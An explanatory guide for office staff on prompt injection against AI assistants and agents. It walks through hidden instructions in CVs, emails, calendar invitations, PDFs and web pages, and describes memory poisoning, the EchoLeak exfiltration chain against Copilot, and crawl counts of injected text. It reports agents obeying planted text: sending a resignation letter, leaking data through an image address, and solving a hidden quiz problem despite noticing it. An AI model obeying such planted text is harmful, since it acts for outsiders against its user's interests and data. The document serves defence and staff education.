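# Prompt injection: what staff need to know when AI tools read documents, email and web pages

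## What prompt injection is and why AI assistants fall for it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows it as an instruction, against the wishes of the user or the company that provides the software. The text can be in a document, email, calendar invitation or web page, and may be invisible to human readers. Researchers first reported the weakness in 2022. It has since become a practical problem for offices because AI products that once only answered questions now open mailboxes, edit files and click through websites for their users.

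### One CV, step by step

A recruiter asks an AI tool to score each job applicant's CV against the requirements of the post. One candidate has added hidden text to their CV, perhaps in white letters on a white page. The text is an instruction to the tool to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter opens the file and sees nothing odd, but the tool recommends an interview.

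*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* uses this example to explain an attack that many web security specialists misunderstand. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the piece, by David C, one of its technical directors, in December 2025. Real applicants have tried the trick too.

The recruiter's tool is an AI assistant, a product built on a language model that answers questions and works on material the user gives it or lets it fetch. When the recruiter asks for a score, the assistant joins together, in order, the provider's standing instructions, the recruiter's request and the words of the CV, including the hidden line. The resulting text is called the context, and it is everything the model has to work from when it answers. The white lettering hid the line from the recruiter, but the assistant includes the CV's words whatever their colour.

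The model then works out which token (a word or a fragment of one) is likely to come next, adds it to the end, and repeats this until the answer is complete. After a request for a score and an honest CV, the likely continuation is a score. But providers have trained these models to follow instructions, and the context now contains an instruction that the recruiter did not write, so an approval is a plausible continuation.

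A language model never checks who wrote which sentence. For the model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". People make this check without noticing. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes an imaginary drive-through customer who orders a burger and also tells the worker to hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker knows what customers may ask for and keeps the drawer shut.

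Providers mark the parts of the context with labels that the user never sees. These separate the provider's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own replies and whatever comes back from a tool such as a web search. Providers train the model to give some of these parts more authority than others, so it is meant to use information from a web page without obeying instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how the labels affect the model internally. They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in each kind of label, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the words were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label itself.

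The researchers then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening. Its reading of who was speaking hardly changed when they removed the labels or put the same wrong label on everything. In further tests, text that sounded like a user registered mostly as the user's even when it was labeled as coming from a tool. The method needs access to a model's internals, so applying the result to closed commercial products takes some inference. Still, the result explains much of why prompt injection works. Despite the labels, the model goes largely by how a passage sounds, which an attacker can control by writing it to sound like the user.

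### From scoring to acting

In the recruiter's case, the harm is that someone gets an interview they did not earn. The same mechanism can do far more harm when the assistant is an agent, meaning it also takes actions such as sending email, editing files or using websites. Agents often work through connectors, which let an assistant read or act in another system, such as a mailbox, calendar or shared drive.

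The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes a case that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found by attacking its own browser agent. An email in the user's inbox contained an injected instruction (the attacker's text, visible or not). When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office message, it came across the email while going through the inbox and sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. After an update, the agent catches this attempt and asks the user how to proceed.

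The CV and the email are both outside material, meaning content that someone other than the user or a trusted colleague could have written or altered. The definition is based on who could have written the content because users can usually tell when a stranger had the chance to do so, even though they can rarely tell that a particular page or message is hostile.

### How the attack got its name

The early reports concerned GPT-3, an OpenAI model that developers could rent and build into their own products. The company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI privately on 3 May 2022 and went public that September, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). On 13 May, a Twitter user called @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 might be open to "a prompt-injection attack". The software developer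 Simon Willison (2025), who is often credited with the term, has pointed out that this post came four months before his own.

Willison's version followed a set of examples that Riley Goodside posted in September 2022. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to write a silly phrase instead, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must never follow them, but GPT-3 wrote the silly phrase again.

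The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole because companies were already building products by combining their own instructions with whatever a customer typed. The same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work. People soon got it to repeat its private instructions, and one of its replies said it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

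All of these are direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types to the assistant. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker with no access to the assistant could plant text in a source it was likely to retrieve. They named this indirect prompt injection, and wrote that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was also the person prompting the model.

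One of their targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. It followed instructions on that page even when the user could not see them. They noted that a user might also deliver the attack by copying a passage from the attacker's website and pasting it into a chat. The attacker can write the instructions in ordinary sentences with almost no knowledge of the model, whereas earlier attacks on machine-learning systems had typically involved powerful algorithms.

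For people who use assistants at work, the indirect form is the main worry, because there the user is the victim.

Jailbreaking means getting a model past its built-in safety rules, usually to obtain something the provider forbids, and the person doing it is normally the user. Prompt injection differs, according to Willison, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, because it requires one person's trusted instructions and someone else's untrusted text in the same prompt. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two.

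People still confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, and some official sources do too. Pillar Security, a vendor, points out that the widely used attack catalogues of OWASP and MITRE both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. Schneier on Security also uses "prompt injection" for both. Anyone buying a product that promises "prompt injection protection" should therefore ask which attacks the seller means.

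### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. Programs use SQL to give commands to a database. A carelessly written website would build a command by pasting a visitor's entry, such as a username, into a half-finished line of SQL. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could change what the command did, and so make the database reveal or delete its contents. The website had meant to treat the entry as data, but it became part of a command, which is also what happens with the CV.

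Programmers solved SQL injection with the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap for the username, and sends the username separately. The database treats whatever fills the gap as a name and never as a command, even if it looks like SQL, so nobody has to recognise suspicious usernames.

In 2022 Willison hoped language models could have the same arrangement, with one slot for the instruction and another for the material. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had two such slots, and that attacks placed in the material still worked on it. Within days, Willison admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he considered the two-slot solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were then designed.

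A product can show its user two boxes, but the contents of both go into one context, and the model runs the same prediction over all of it. David C describes the main defences: detecting attacks, training models to prioritise real instructions over anything in the data that looks like one, and marking the data as data. These help, but they can't guarantee that instructions and data stay separate, as a parameterised query does, because the model has no built-in distinction between the two. A filter that blocks known attack phrases is weaker still, because there are endless ways to reword a sentence. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

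SQL injection remained a problem for years even though a fix was available. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was at the core of many websites and few of their owners had dealt with the risk. The defaults changed only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. David C fears that organisations are now repeating this with generative AI by building it into most of their applications before thinking about prompt injection.

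### An "inherently confusable deputy"

David C suggests thinking of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, the security term for a program that uses its permissions for the benefit of someone who lacks them. The candidate with the hidden text has no power to put a name on the interview list. The recruiter's tool has some, and the hidden text gets the tool to use it on the candidate's behalf.

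In ordinary software, programmers can fix this fault by making the deputy check whose request it is handling and what that person may do. A language model is "inherently confusable" because it has no firm record of whose words are whose, which leaves programmers no dependable place to add such a check. Fixing one instance of the confusion therefore doesn't prevent the next.

Anyone responsible for such a system should expect some risk that no product removes, and try to make attacks less likely and less harmful. If the assistant can operate other systems, they should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those systems. David C also likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. An assistant working through email from strangers could then do only what the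 organisation would let a stranger do. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the task.

Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports wide agreement that the only way to avoid these attacks is to stop using language models, but adds that this is no longer really possible.

### What it shares with malware and phishing

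Malware is a program that runs on the victim's machine, and antivirus software looks for it in files. The instruction in the recruiter's CV is a sentence, not a program, so a virus scanner has no malware to detect. Prompt injection can still have effects similar to those of malware. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an assistant able to both read and send email could pass an injected instruction from one mailbox to the next, as a computer worm spreads. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as only the first step of a longer attack, whose later stages (keeping a foothold, moving to other systems) are familiar from malware.

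Prompt injection is more often compared to phishing. A phishing email deceives a person into giving something away, and OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as the same sort of trick played on an AI. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which is about the company's browser agent, adds that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

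The Decoder calls the comparison with phishing misleading. It argues that phishing exploits inattention, trust and time pressure, which employers can address through training, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that the provider should fix. Talk of scams therefore shifts responsibility to users. The objection is largely right that the provider has to fix the problem. The recruiter was not careless and never saw the injected sentence, so reading more carefully would not have helped. The comparison works better as a description of the attacks, which OpenAI says have moved from blunt commands towards plausible business messages. It also fits because people may have to manage the threat for years without ever ending it.

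### Whether training could make it rare enough

If prompt injection is like phishing, it may not need a perfect cure. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and some of the lies will succeed. Employers keep the service open anyway, but they give the worker rules and cap the refunds.

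OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT try to leak private information to a third party ("exfiltration" in security writing). It says most of those it knows of fail because the agent's training leads it to refuse. For the rest, OpenAI relies on measures such as approval requests, in which the agent asks the user to allow an action before taking it. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human worker does, but says using one will not always be feasible or affordable.

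Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" in November 2025 while aiming for agents that can take on high-value tasks without significant risk from it. In 2026, The Decoder published *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, about a later Claude model. The headline is based on that model's attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the model did what the attacker wanted, so optimists can point to real progress.

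Willison was unpersuaded in October 2025, before those results. Willison (2025) argues in *Prompt injection* that "99% is a failing grade" in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining one per cent. Ye and colleagues give a reason to think that attacks that get through will exist. A model might resist an injected instruction because it recognises that the words came from a web page and carry no authority, which would work against any wording. Or it might resist because the words resemble attacks from its training, which protects it only until someone writes something unfamiliar. They interpret the evidence as showing that current defences depend mostly on resemblance. According to Schneier on Security, nobody yet knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them.

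Much of this disagreement is about what kind of failure people have in mind. Many offices could tolerate an assistant that failed at random on one document in a hundred, as they tolerate human error. But an attacker who can keep trying and see what works can succeed more often than that. A criminal group can do this by buying the same assistant and practising on it, whereas a job applicant generally gets one attempt and never sees the score. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes OpenAI as hoping to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation", which would discourage the applicant well before it discouraged the criminals.

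A low success rate for attacks doesn't contradict David C either. He accepts that training can make attacks harder, and asks whether the system can tolerate the ones that still get through. A recruiter who interviews the wrong person loses an hour, but a finance team whose agent pays the wrong account may not get the money back, so even very rare successful attacks could be too many for the finance team.

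## Finding where outside material enters your work with AI

The recruiter in the CV example chose to give the CV to the assistant, but the employee whose agent sent a resignation letter had not chosen the email that caused it. Anyone whose assistant can search a mailbox or shared drive is in the employee's position, because the assistant selects much of what it reads.

It helps to list every route by which text reaches the assistant, noting who can add text to each one and what the user must do before the assistant reads it. The assistant's settings usually show which connectors are active and whether web search and memory are on. The sources cited under recent answers can also reveal connectors that people approved months ago and forgot. The IT department can say which connectors the employer switched on for everybody.

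### Files and images the user supplies

Uploaded files are the easiest route to notice because the user attaches them, but it is harder to tell who wrote them. A colleague's report may include paragraphs pasted from a supplier's brochure or a table exported from a website. TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* mentions a case in which one hidden line in a Word document could rewrite figures in a spreadsheet and pass into the next file. So a file from a trusted colleague can contain outside material that the colleague never saw.

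Images let in outside material in a similar way. Many assistants can read the words in a scanned letter, a photographed receipt or a screenshot, so whoever produced the letter or receipt can put text in front of the assistant. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) includes images and audio among the inputs that can carry an attack. Some agents also take screenshots as they work and read whatever is on display, even though the user has attached nothing.

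### Mail, invitations and shared files

Anyone who knows your email address can put text in your mailbox, and an AI assistant connected to it can read that text even if you never open the message. When you ask a question, the assistant typically searches your mailbox and files, picks out passages that look relevant and adds them to its context.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that relied on this step. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email, and Copilot's search retrieved it later, when the employee asked about something else. The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft had fixed it by May and knew of no real attack that had used it. The fix blocked that attack, but outside email can still reach Copilot this way because people want it to search their mailboxes.

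This undermines a habit staff learned from phishing training. A user can spot a suspicious email, rightly leave it alone, and then ask an AI tool to summarize the inbox. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that the message may come back as an urgent recommendation from a tool the user trusts.

Calendar invitations are easier to overlook. Nassi and colleagues, using only their own accounts, attacked Google's Gemini assistants through invitations, emails and shared documents. The sender needed only the user's address and could put the injected instruction in the subject line of the email or invitation. The instruction took effect when the user asked an everyday question about emails, meetings or files. Google has since added defences, including more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions.

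Many email programs add an invitation to the calendar before the user has accepted it. ITWeb reports a 49% rise in attacks through calendar invitations, citing KnowBe4, a company that sells security training. That figure is for phishing in general and doesn't measure how many invitations contained instructions for an AI, but it suggests that attackers already find the route useful.

Anyone who can edit files on a shared drive, or share a new file with the user, can add text that the assistant may read. Folders where clients or suppliers upload documents belong on the list even if the drive feels internal. How soon the assistant reads a planted file depends on the product. Nassi and colleagues treat requests for recent emails or upcoming meetings as common, and requests for recent documents as less common. But an assistant that searches the whole drive for every question could find the file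 on the first day.

Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attack may be possible without any direct input from the user. This could happen, for example, when a user has set up the assistant to prepare a briefing every morning, because it then reads new mail without being asked.

### Web pages

A website can include text from its owner and from anyone the owner allows to post, such as reviewers, sellers, commenters and employers advertising jobs. A well-known site may therefore contain text from thousands of strangers.

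The assistant may read a page because the user gave it a link or asked about a page open in the browser. It may also run its own web search, in which case the user doesn't choose the pages and may see only the few that the answer cites.

### Saved memory

Many assistants have a memory that stores notes about the user, such as a preferred writing style or the names of regular contacts. The assistant can add these notes to later conversations without any action by the user. Anyone who uses a web page or message to get a sentence into the memory can therefore influence answers weeks after that page or message is gone.

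Microsoft found companies doing this to promote themselves. They put a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different examples from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. The results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several of the behaviours in its own Copilot.

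The button needs one click. When the assistant reads a document, email or web page, hidden text in it can also instruct the assistant to change its memory. Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, they are listed under "Personalization" in the chat settings.

### Why the assistant may receive text that nobody can see

A browser uses a web page's code to draw what the reader sees. The code can also contain programmers' comments, descriptions for search engines, and text styled to be tiny, transparent or the same colour as the background. Many emails use the same kind of code. A Word file can hold comments, tracked changes and document properties that do not appear on the printed page.

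A PDF combines instructions for drawing the page with a layer of text that software can extract. People need this layer to search a document, copy a passage or have the words read aloud. It usually matches the page, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Some characters are invisible wherever they appear. Microsoft (2026) describes one set, called Unicode tag characters, that mirrors the ordinary alphabet. Most fonts don't display them, but a language model that receives the raw text may be able to read them. They also have a legitimate use in the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales.

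Arntz notes that whether any of this reaches the model depends on how the product extracts and prepares the material. One assistant may discard a comment that another passes on. Users can't tell which will happen by looking at the page.

### The quiz with a sixth problem

A PDF's text layer can contain material that does not appear on the displayed page. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment with two PDFs of an algebra quiz that looked identical when displayed. Each had five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second PDF had extra material in its text layer, including a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation.

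The text layer also contained items that looked more like an attack: a request for any AI solver to identify its provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*. Two of the visible problems came in reverse order.

Howard gave each PDF to two assistants, Claude and Codex, in fresh sessions with the same request for a complete worked answer sheet. With the first PDF, both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge. With the second PDF, both also solved the sixth problem correctly.

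Both had noticed something odd. Claude wrote that the extra problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the answer for completeness. Codex wrote that "Embedded AI-directed notes are treated as document content, not instructions", yet it solved the extra problem too. Both ignored the line from the film and the signature request, neither visibly answered the question about its identity, and both kept the visible problems in their printed order.

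The assistants refused the requests that looked like tampering but carried out the one that looked like part of the job. This fits Ye and colleagues' suggestion that current defences depend mostly on whether the wording resembles known attacks. Howard ran each PDF only once per assistant, so the four answer sheets cannot give a failure rate, and nobody outside the two companies knows exactly how each product processed the files. The answer sheets do show that an assistant can notice hidden material, tell the user about it and still let it change the work.

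A teacher would notice six answers to a five-question quiz, but an extra point in a summary of a 60-page contract would be much harder to spot.

### How many web pages contain injected instructions

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and two colleagues made one of the first large counts of prompt injections on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), taken from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then grouped similar matches and inspected them by hand, because tutorials and news stories about the attack contain the same phrases. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to an AI, on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts.

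Two services that catalogue internet-connected computers supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387 confirmed instances. The researchers had searched those services specifically for injection phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures can measure how common the practice is. Those figures are 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion, or about 8 per million.

An assistant that reads 50 web pages on each of 250 working days reads 12,500 pages a year. At 8 per million, it would encounter an injected instruction about once in ten years. But the pages it reads for work aren't a random sample of the web. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites, but job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even near the top of the rankings. Someone who uses an assistant to research vacancies or products all day would probably encounter more injected instructions.

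The true number is also higher than 8 per million, by an unknown amount. The keyword search missed any wording not on its list, most instructions in languages other than English, and all instructions inside images. Common Crawl has few pages that require a login, and a site can show one version of a page to an AI agent and a harmless version to everyone else, including the crawler.

The omissions probably matter most for the more skilful attacks. The email in the Copilot case got past Microsoft's detection system because it read like a normal request to the human recipient. A list of well-known attack phrases would likely miss it too.

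#### What the instructions were for

Few of the instructions Khodayari and Acharya found were attempts to steal anything. Some had more than one purpose, so the figures below add up to more than the total of 15,387.

| Purpose | Instances |
|---|---:|
| Spoiling the AI's output, for example with random numbers | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 |
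| Replacing the AI's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtaining secrets or private instructions | 13 |

Website owners wrote 80.6% of the prompt injections found in Common Crawl. People who supplied listings such as job adverts wrote 17.6%, and users wrote the other 1.8% in comments. Many owners seem to have been defending their sites against programs that copy content in bulk. Others may have been joking, since one common pattern asks the AI for a story. The researchers classify instructions that spoil an AI's output as attacks, but an office assistant that reads one is usually not the intended target.

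These instructions tend to stay in place. The team found copies of some affected pages from a year earlier, and about 66% of those copies already contained such an instruction. The instructions are also widely copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all instances.

Google ran its own search of Common Crawl and also found pranks, attempts to win better placement in AI answers, and attempts to keep AI away. It found a few malicious instructions, mostly crude, and judged that many were experiments by individual site owners. Repeated scans showed a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could have started from a very small base. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published further real examples in the same week.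 Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that by August criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

#### Where they were, and how often models obeyed

About 70% of the instances that Khodayari and Acharya confirmed were in places a browser never displays. More than half of all instances were in HTTP headers, the technical notes a web server sends along with a page. An assistant that receives only the words of the page would never get these. Most of the rest were in the part of the page that browsers display, but styling often hid them, for instance by matching the text color to the background. Overall, about 87% were invisible to a human visitor, and only 236 of the confirmed instances would have been visible.

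They then chose 100 different injections and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. With plain text, the models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs overall, and the small models did so in 8%. With formats that kept the page's structure, the overall rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

The likely reason is that a page's code gives the model clues, such as whether a sentence was in a comment or had invisible styling. Converting the page to plain text removes those clues, so the sentence looks like any other. Copying a whole page and pasting the words into a chat may well remove the clues too.

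Part of the difference arose because the two longest formats often exceeded what a model could take in. Between a fifth and a quarter of those runs failed with an error, which doesn't show that the model resisted the injected instructions. The "snapshot" format, a compact outline of the page as displayed, is a better comparison. Only 3.5% of its runs failed, yet the models obeyed in just 1.1%, so keeping the structure does appear to help.

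In six runs, a model pointed out the injected instruction and followed it anyway, much as Claude and Codex did with the quiz. All the runs were single summaries, so the rates don't apply to an agent working through a long task. They also don't apply to an instruction written for one particular assistant.

### What Barracuda found in phishing emails

The sender of an email can choose the target, whereas a website owner has to wait for an assistant to visit. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a campaign, described by Barracuda in October 2026, in which each email targeted both a person and an AI tool. The email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. The part aimed at the person was a password-protected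 attachment, with the password in the message. Opening it would lead to stolen login details or malware.

The email contained a hidden instruction for the assistant. If the recipient ignored the email, the instruction could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in a summary, giving the attacker a second chance.

Barracuda listed four common ways to hide such text: comments in the email's code, invisible styling, encoded data and characters with no width. It also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Another example was a CV much like the one the recruiter received.

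Barracuda sells email security, and its *Threat Spotlight* (2025), an earlier article on attacks against AI tools, advertises the company's own protection. That is no reason to doubt that the emails exist, but Barracuda has an interest in making the threat look large. Its account of the campaign shows that criminals have tried this, but not how many inboxes they have reached or how often an assistant followed their instructions.

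Counting such emails is difficult even for a company that sees a great many of them. Microsoft set up a search for the invisible tag characters to find hidden instructions to AI. On 9 February 2026, matches surged to more than 1.3 million messages in a day. Researchers examined a sample and found no instructions to an AI. A mass phishing campaign was using the characters to split words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognise them. Most matches before the surge were harmless, and many came from email security systems and from researchers testing the technique.

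A headline about millions of emails with "AI attack characters" would have been accurate but badly misleading. Readers who see such a figure should find out whether anyone opened the messages and checked what the hidden text was for.

### One analyst's list

Ines Falk is a fictional purchasing analyst at a group of hospitals. She compares suppliers, checks invoices and writes a monthly report on spending. Her AI assistant has connectors to her mailbox, her calendar and the department's shared drive. It can search the web, and its memory is on. It also prepares a briefing for her at 7.30 each morning.

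She began with the files she uploads, because she remembered those. When she checked the settings page, she remembered the briefing, which uses her new mail and invitations before she sits down. A colleague then pointed out that suppliers upload their bids to a folder on the shared drive. She left out the department's budget spreadsheet because only three colleagues can edit it and they type in the figures themselves.

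| Route | Who can write to it | What makes the assistant read it |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded quotes, contracts and spreadsheets | Suppliers, including through text that colleagues paste into their own files | Ines attaches the file |
| Email | Anyone who has her address | Ines asks about her inbox or a related subject, or the morning briefing runs; she need not open the message |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send her an invitation, because her email program adds it automatically | Ines asks about her day, or the morning briefing runs |
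| Shared drive | Colleagues with editing rights, and suppliers who upload bids | Ines asks any work question, because the assistant searches the drive each time |
| Web pages | Site owners, sellers, reviewers and commenters | Ines gives it a link, or asks something that leads it to search the web |
| Images | Suppliers who send scanned delivery notes, and drivers who photograph damaged goods | Ines attaches the image |
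| Saved memory | Ines, the assistant itself, and anyone whose link or document gets the assistant to save a note | Nothing further; the assistant can use its notes in any new conversation |

Ines opened the memory page to fill in the last row and found a note she did not recognise. It named a glove manufacturer as a trusted source for price comparisons. She remembered clicking a summary button on the manufacturer's website in the spring, and she had used the assistant to compare glove prices twice since then.

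## Judging what an attack could do in a given task

The note about the glove manufacturer may have biased two price comparisons, but Ines can delete the note and run them again. Someone with worse intentions could have used the same kind of button, or an email, or a bid in the suppliers' folder. The harm they could do would depend mostly on what her assistant can read, send and change. She can work that out before starting a task, without knowing who might attack or what they would write.

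### Five kinds of harm

An assistant that can only read and reply can still give a distorted answer, as the recruiter's tool did when it recommended the candidate with the hidden text. The damage depends on what people do with the answer. A slanted summary of a conference report may waste ten minutes, but if the assistant ranks the fourth-best bid first, it could cost a hospital money for as long as the contract lasts.

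Most products turn some of the model's text into clickable links, images or formatted notices. An attacker can therefore use the answer to show a malicious link or a false warning, such as a notice that the user must log in again. The user still has to click, but the notice appears in the assistant's own window, where people don't expect text from an attacker.

An attack can leak data only if the assistant has access to private information and a way to send it to the attacker. The user may not have to do anything except ask a question.

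An attack can cause an unwanted action only if the AI tool is an agent. The resignation letter was one such action. An agent with access to a purchasing system might also place an order or change a supplier's bank details.

An attack can make a lasting change to the assistant's memory only if the product has a memory. This harm comes last because a saved note can bring any of the other harms into a later conversation, even one where the user supplies no outside material. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One of the methods was to poison an agent's memory, and one of the targets was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

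The order is based on what the assistant must be able to do for each attack to work, which is a poor guide to how serious the result will be. For example, a distorted answer that persuades a finance team to pay a false invoice is worse than a leak of the canteen menu.

### Willison's three conditions for a data leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an assistant that combines three things:

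- access to private data
- exposure to outside material
- a way to send information out.

An assistant can leak private information when it has access to that information, reads content from strangers and can send data out. Each of these is there for a good reason. People connect an assistant to their mailbox because they want it to use private information, and much of their mail comes from strangers. Removing any one of the three blocks the leak.

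If the assistant has no access to private data, an attacker can give it instructions, but it has nothing worth sending. If it reads no outside material, it may have access to every salary in the company and be able to email anyone, but no outsider can give it instructions. If it can't send information out, it may follow an injected instruction to collect the salaries, but they stay in a chat that only the user can see.

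An attacker can distort an AI tool's answer using only the outside material it reads. The recruiter's tool didn't have to look up anything confidential or contact anyone, because the attacker only wanted to influence the answer the recruiter would read. The same is true of a false warning. Unwanted actions and changes to memory also require the tool to be able to act or save notes. Blocking every route by which a tool can send data out therefore prevents data leaks but does little to prevent these other attacks.

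Users can easily overlook some of the private data in a task. It includes anything they typed, pasted or attached earlier in the same conversation, since all of that is normally still in the context. If a user asks about a competitor's web page in the morning and attaches the salary review to the same chat after lunch, the context then holds both untrusted web content and private data.

The routes by which data can leave are even harder to spot. Email is the obvious one, but Willison points out that any tool that can request something from the web can also send data out, even one that only loads an image. To show an image from a website, the browser requests the image's address from that website. The address can contain extra text, and the website's owner can record every address requested. If the assistant writes a confidential figure into an image's address, the website's owner receives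 the figure when the browser tries to load the image. A link works the same way once the user clicks it.

An attack can also leak information through the user, even when the assistant can't send anything itself. For example, an injected instruction in a supplier's message could lead the assistant to mention a rival's price in its draft reply. If the user sends the draft without reading it closely, the price leaks.

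Willison lists 17 products in which researchers found this kind of leak between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and several from Google and Microsoft. The companies fixed almost all of the leaks promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That makes sense, since customers would not accept an assistant that couldn't see their files or read their mail.

A company can do this for its own product, but not for combinations that users put together themselves. If someone links a mailbox from one company to a web tool from another, neither company will have checked the pair. A single connector can also meet all three conditions. Willison gives the example of a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report faults. The connector let an assistant read fault reports that anyone could post, look inside private projects, and publish what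 it found there.

### EchoLeak, from the email to the possible leak

EchoLeak, the attack that reached Microsoft 365 Copilot through an ordinary-looking email, met all three conditions, although Microsoft had tried to stop data from getting out. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The attack went as follows.

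1. The attacker emailed an employee. The message never mentioned AI, which helped it past Microsoft's detector for injected instructions. The researchers made it long and covered many staff matters, such as onboarding and leave, so that some part of it would seem relevant to many different questions.
2. Later the employee asked Copilot about one of those matters, and Copilot put part of the attacker's email into its context alongside internal documents.
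3. Following the injected instruction, the model picked out the most sensitive information in the context and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot had a filter to remove outside links and images, but the researchers had found a way of writing them that the filter did not recognise.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image. Microsoft allowed images only from a list of approved sites, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. That service passed the request, with the sensitive information in it, to the attacker's server.

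The employee would have seen an answer to the question. Reddy and Gujral write that the leak would have looked like a broken link or image. The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source, so the list of sources under the answer would not have helped the employee notice the attack.

The user only asked a work question. They did not open the email, approve a request or ignore a warning. As far as the discoverers know, neither a change in behaviour nor any setting available to administrators would have prevented the leak. An employer investigating such a case would have no reason to discipline anyone.

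The attack could take only what was in Copilot's context at the time. According to Ravia, that meant the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched to answer the question, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot could fetch from mail, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, so the context might have held a great deal. But an employee who asked about parking would probably have exposed less than one who asked about a planned merger.

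#### What Microsoft fixed, and whether anyone was harmed

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June under the number CVE-2025-32711 (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws). In the advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft described the flaw as "fully mitigated" and answered "No" to whether anyone had exploited it.

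The same entry gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score measures how bad an attack would be if someone carried it out, not how much damage has been done.

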